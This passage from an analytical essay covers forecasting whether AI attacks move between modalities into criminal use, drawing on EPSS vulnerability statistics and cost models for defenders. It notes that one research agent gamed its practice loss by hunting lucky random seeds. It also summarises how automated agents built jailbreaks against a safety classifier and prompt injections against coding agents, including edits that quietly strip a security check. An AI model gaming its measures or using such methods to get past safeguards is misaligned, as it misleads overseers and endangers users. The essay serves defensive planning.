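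The researchers trained the system on data up to the end of October 2022, scored the published flaws on 1 December, and checked which ones attackers tried during the next 30 days. At the threshold that best balanced missed attacks against wasted work, EPSS flagged 3.5% of roughly 192,000 flaws:

Flagged: 0.035 × 192,000 ≈ 6,700

Flagged and attacked: 0.785 × 6,700 ≈ 5,300

All attacked flaws: 5,300 / 0.678 ≈ 7,800

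So 78.5% of its warnings were correct, and it caught 67.8% of the attacked flaws, missing about 2,500. The usual severity score, which measures how bad a flaw is rather than how likely an attack is, did far worse. At its best threshold, only 6.5% of the flaws it flagged were attacked, and it caught 32.3% of all attacked flaws.

Version 5 of EPSS came out in June 2026. According to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, it scored 0.633 on a scale where a perfect system gets 1 and random guessing gets about 0.025. Version 4 scored 0.514 on the same data. Version 3 had scored 0.78, but on different data, so the lower scores since then don't mean that EPSS got worse. Empirical Security helps develop EPSS, and outsiders can't easily check its figures. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out that the developers don't share the underlying data, model or code.

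### Why 1.4% is a useful but slippery number

Most recorded flaws are never used in an attack. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports figures from the security company VulnCheck, which by 13 November had counted 100,222 flaws published in 2026 and 1,363 known to have been exploited, or about 1.4%. A forecaster who predicted that no flaw would be exploited would be right about more than 98% of them but would miss every one that attackers used.

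The percentage of flaws that attackers exploit depends heavily on what counts as exploitation. Jacobs and colleagues found that attackers had tried to exploit 6.4% of all flaws between mid-2016 and the end of 2022, but they counted any recorded attempt, even failed attempts on computers that didn't have the flaw. By contrast, Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers counted only 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026.

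Sources also disagree about whether the share of published flaws that are exploited is changing. VulnCheck says it has stayed level. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that the number of published flaws rose 105% in a year while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37%, which would mean the share fell by about a third. But the government's list is incomplete. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, describes attacks on eight flaws in a medical records program, none of which was on the list.

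Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, is designed not to show the ratio of the two counts. More organisations can now issue identification numbers for flaws, so the count of published flaws has grown partly for reasons unrelated to danger.

All these counts support the conclusion that proof an attack works is weak evidence that criminals will use it. But 1.4% shouldn't be read as the chance that an AI attack will move from research into crime, because many software flaws affect a single obscure program, while prompt injection affects a whole class of products.

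Defenders also can't expect an equivalent of EPSS for attacks that move between modalities. EPSS was trained on 6.4 million records of attacks on 12,243 flaws, but the table of past moves has only eight rows. Even EPSS can't score a flaw that nobody has reported, and a similar model would have much the same problem with an attack that nobody has yet tried in audio.

### Four possible warning signs

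Lacking data, a forecaster can look for events that came before earlier moves.

When a new kind of input comes into wide use, demonstrations of attacks through it are likely to follow. Instructions hidden in pictures appeared in the same year as chatbots that could read them. The three years since then suggest that wide use is a poor predictor of whether criminals will adopt such attacks.

The best sign that criminals will soon move has been that defenders closed a route, as with PDF spam and the macro block. Defenders can't tell from this where the criminals will go, and the criminals may not move at all, since most checks in the criminologists' review found no displacement.

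Of the four signs, only public tools have had their predictive value properly measured. Jacobs and colleagues tested a rule of fixing every flaw that Metasploit, a free toolkit of ready-made attacks, can exploit. Attackers tried 60.5% of those flaws within the month, which makes a ready-made tool a strong warning. But the rule covered only 14.9% of all the flaws that were attacked, so the lack of a tool for a flaw is weak evidence that it won't be attacked.

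The sign may also be getting harder to interpret. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, reports that fake AI-written exploits are now common for well-known flaws, and that many code repositories contain no exploit at all. A simple count of repositories would therefore overstate the danger.

A low payoff for attackers probably explains why the other signs give false alarms. For example, chatbots could already read pictures when attackers had little to steal through them. The relevant payoff is how much more the new method earns than the cheapest old one, and outsiders can rarely measure that in advance.

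The four signs fit the past cases partly because they were derived from those cases. Writing down forecasts now, each with a date and a probability, would test the signs more fairly. For example, a demonstration of a resampling attack, the audio version of image scaling, seems plausible on a real product because voice assistants are widely used and can do more than they once could. Criminals have less reason to use such an attack while they can still use plain hidden text.

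Forecasters can grade such predictions with the Brier score, the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gave the demonstration a 70% chance would score 0.09 if it happened and 0.49 if it didn't, and lower is better. A low score can still mislead when events are rare. EPSS scored 0.016, which sounds almost perfect, but giving every flaw the average chance of about 4% would have scored 0.039.

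### AI agents that develop attacks

Much of the delay in moving attacks between modalities has come from a shortage of people working on the problem. AI agents could remove that shortage. *Claudini* (2026), first released in March, describes an agent that had 33 published attack methods, their results and a program for testing new ones under a fixed computing budget. The agent proposed a method, wrote the code, tested it and used the results to plan the next attempt, usually without human help.

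The first target was an open OpenAI model that decides whether messages are safe. The researchers tested the methods on 40 requests the agent had not seen, all about weapons of mass destruction. The best published method got past the model 47.5% of the time. In two separate runs of 100 attempts each, the agent produced methods that succeeded 75% and 80% of the time.

In another run, the agent practised on three small models by trying to make them output random tokens. The researchers then used its methods for prompt injection against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist such attacks. The best method succeeded on all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best published method after automatic tuning. The agent had never worked on that model or task, so its methods transferred to both.

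Most of the progress came from combining published methods and adjusting their settings. Agents that started with only one method, GCG, and internet access did much worse. The best of these agents had a loss of 2.12 instead of 0.12, where loss measures how far a model is from producing the required text. This comparison used only losses, so the effect on the success rate is unknown. When one agent ran out of ideas, it began to cheat by searching for lucky random starting points, which lowered its practice loss but didn't help on new requests.

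The agents can still be dangerous even if they rely on published work, because GCG and the scaling attack on Gemini both combined published ideas. An agent with a good library of such work might have found either one sooner, though the scaling attack couldn't have come before there were assistants worth attacking. The agent in *Claudini* also needed full access to the models it attacked.

*Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, July 2026) describes an agent that attacks coding agents it can reach only from outside. The agent records why each attack succeeded, what condition made it possible and what evidence would prove the explanation wrong. One of its 117 explanations is that a series of edits can remove a security check even though each edit looks routine.

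With one attempt per new task, attacks based on these explanations succeeded 47.0% of the time, compared with 32.8% for the best competing automatic method. The benchmarks' own published attacks averaged about 37% and did slightly better than the explanation-based attacks on one of the three benchmarks. The explanations also helped defenders, as fixes aimed at the recorded conditions cut the attack success rate on another benchmark by 41 percentage points.

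Writing down the condition an attack depends on could also help forecasters. The image-scaling attack, for example, needs software that gives the model a different version of a file from the one a person checks. Audio resampling, video frame selection and document conversion might also do this, so forecasters could look there for similar attacks.

Neither project tests a move between modalities. *Claudini* covers only text, and Mao and colleagues reuse their explanations with other models, tasks and agent software. People have tested such moves by hand. Best-of-N used one search procedure on text, images and speech, although its designers chose the alterations for each modality. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) applied GCG to a malware detector about two years after GCG first appeared as an attack on chatbots. A direct test of automation would give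 an agent only text and image attacks, ask it to attack an audio model, and measure how long the agent took.

### The case for preparing early

Preparing early makes the most sense when the attack is already public and the fix takes little effort. For example, antialiasing was published as an easy defense against image-scaling attacks about three years before chatbots began to read pictures. A company can look for such cases by testing every known attack in each new modality before release, and agents like those in *Claudini* should make this testing easier.

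Early preparation also matters because developers who release a model for download can't recall the copies, so a later fix won't reach users who keep the old version. Even a company that controls its product may respond too late. Baines reports that attackers began using five of the medical-records flaws within 24 hours after the flaws received their public numbers.

That case may not be typical. According to KIberblick, VulnCheck found a median of 120 days from publication to exploitation in 2025 and 80 days in the first half of 2026. But Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reports a figure from the security company Rapid7 that implies a median of less than a week. The two companies must be counting different sets of flaws, so defenders can't derive a single safe delay from these figures.

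### The case for responding fast

Most techniques in the literature have no known criminal use. Defenders who wait for real attacks avoid building defences against these techniques, and they can see what form an attack takes instead of guessing.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a defender can learn from one example of an attack. The defender received one successful example of each of six kinds of text jailbreak. A language model then wrote about 1,000 imitations of each kind, aimed at different harmful requests, and the defender used them to train a filter that checks users' messages.

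The best filter cut the success rate of the kinds of jailbreak it had seen by a factor of more than 240. It cut the success rate of unseen variants, such as a Morse code cipher when the example used a different code, by a factor of more than 15. It blocked few additional harmless messages. A filter that searched for fixed text patterns also did well against the original attacks but much worse against the variants. Spam fighters found the same with image fingerprints.

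However, the researchers produced the variants themselves, so the new filter was not tested against attackers who kept working until they beat it. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks beat many filters that had looked just as strong. Peng and colleagues also assume that someone can recognise a successful jailbreak after it happens. To do that for a new modality, a company would need to keep recordings or images and be able to check them, so even a fast response needs some preparation. All six kinds of attack were text, and it is unclear whether imitations of one spoken jailbreak would train an audio filter as well.

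### When is it cheaper to wait?

Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, give a simple rule for a model that resists attacks but makes more ordinary mistakes. Let A be the normal model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by using the resistant model. They assume that every attack fools the normal model, that attacks give the resistant one no extra trouble, and that all mistakes cost the same. The two models then cost the same when

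z = A × p

Suppose a successful attack costs the same as an ordinary mistake. If the normal model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the resistant model is worthwhile only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies shouldn't buy a resistant model, but they acknowledge that this depends on the costs being equal. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, the resistant model is worthwhile if it loses less than about 8.7 points.

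Their rule assumes that attacks are already happening. For an attack that may never come, a company also has to consider how long a fix would take. Suppose it runs a voice assistant for 24 months, and a known text attack may reach speech in month 12. All the figures here are invented. An early defence costs $200,000, and a defence built in a hurry costs $100,000 because the company can copy the real attack. Until the company has a defence, the attack does $600,000 of damage a month. Once a defence is running, its false alarms cost F a month. If q is the chance that the attack comes and d is the delay in months before the fix, the expected costs are:

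Prepare early = $200,000 + 24F

Respond = q × [$100,000 + $600,000 × d + (12 − d) × F]

| Chance of attack | Delay before the fix | False alarms per month | Prepare early | Respond | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 month | $5,000 | $320,000 | $151,000 | Respond |
| 60% | 1 month | $5,000 | $320,000 | $453,000 | Prepare |
| 20% | 3 months | $5,000 | $320,000 | $389,000 | Prepare |
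| 20% | 3 months | $20,000 | $680,000 | $416,000 | Respond |

With a one-month delay and few false alarms, the choice changes at a probability of about 42%. Forecasts of criminal use are rarely accurate enough to distinguish a 30% chance from a 50% chance, so the company may learn more by running a drill to measure its own delay and false alarms.

The figures in the table also depend on the early defence working. A defence against XLL files, for example, would have missed the disk images used in 2022. If the early defence had an even chance of missing the real attack, the company might have to pay for a response as well. In the second row, that would add 0.6 × 0.5 × $700,000 = $210,000 to the cost of preparing early, bringing it to $530,000, and responding would again be cheaper.
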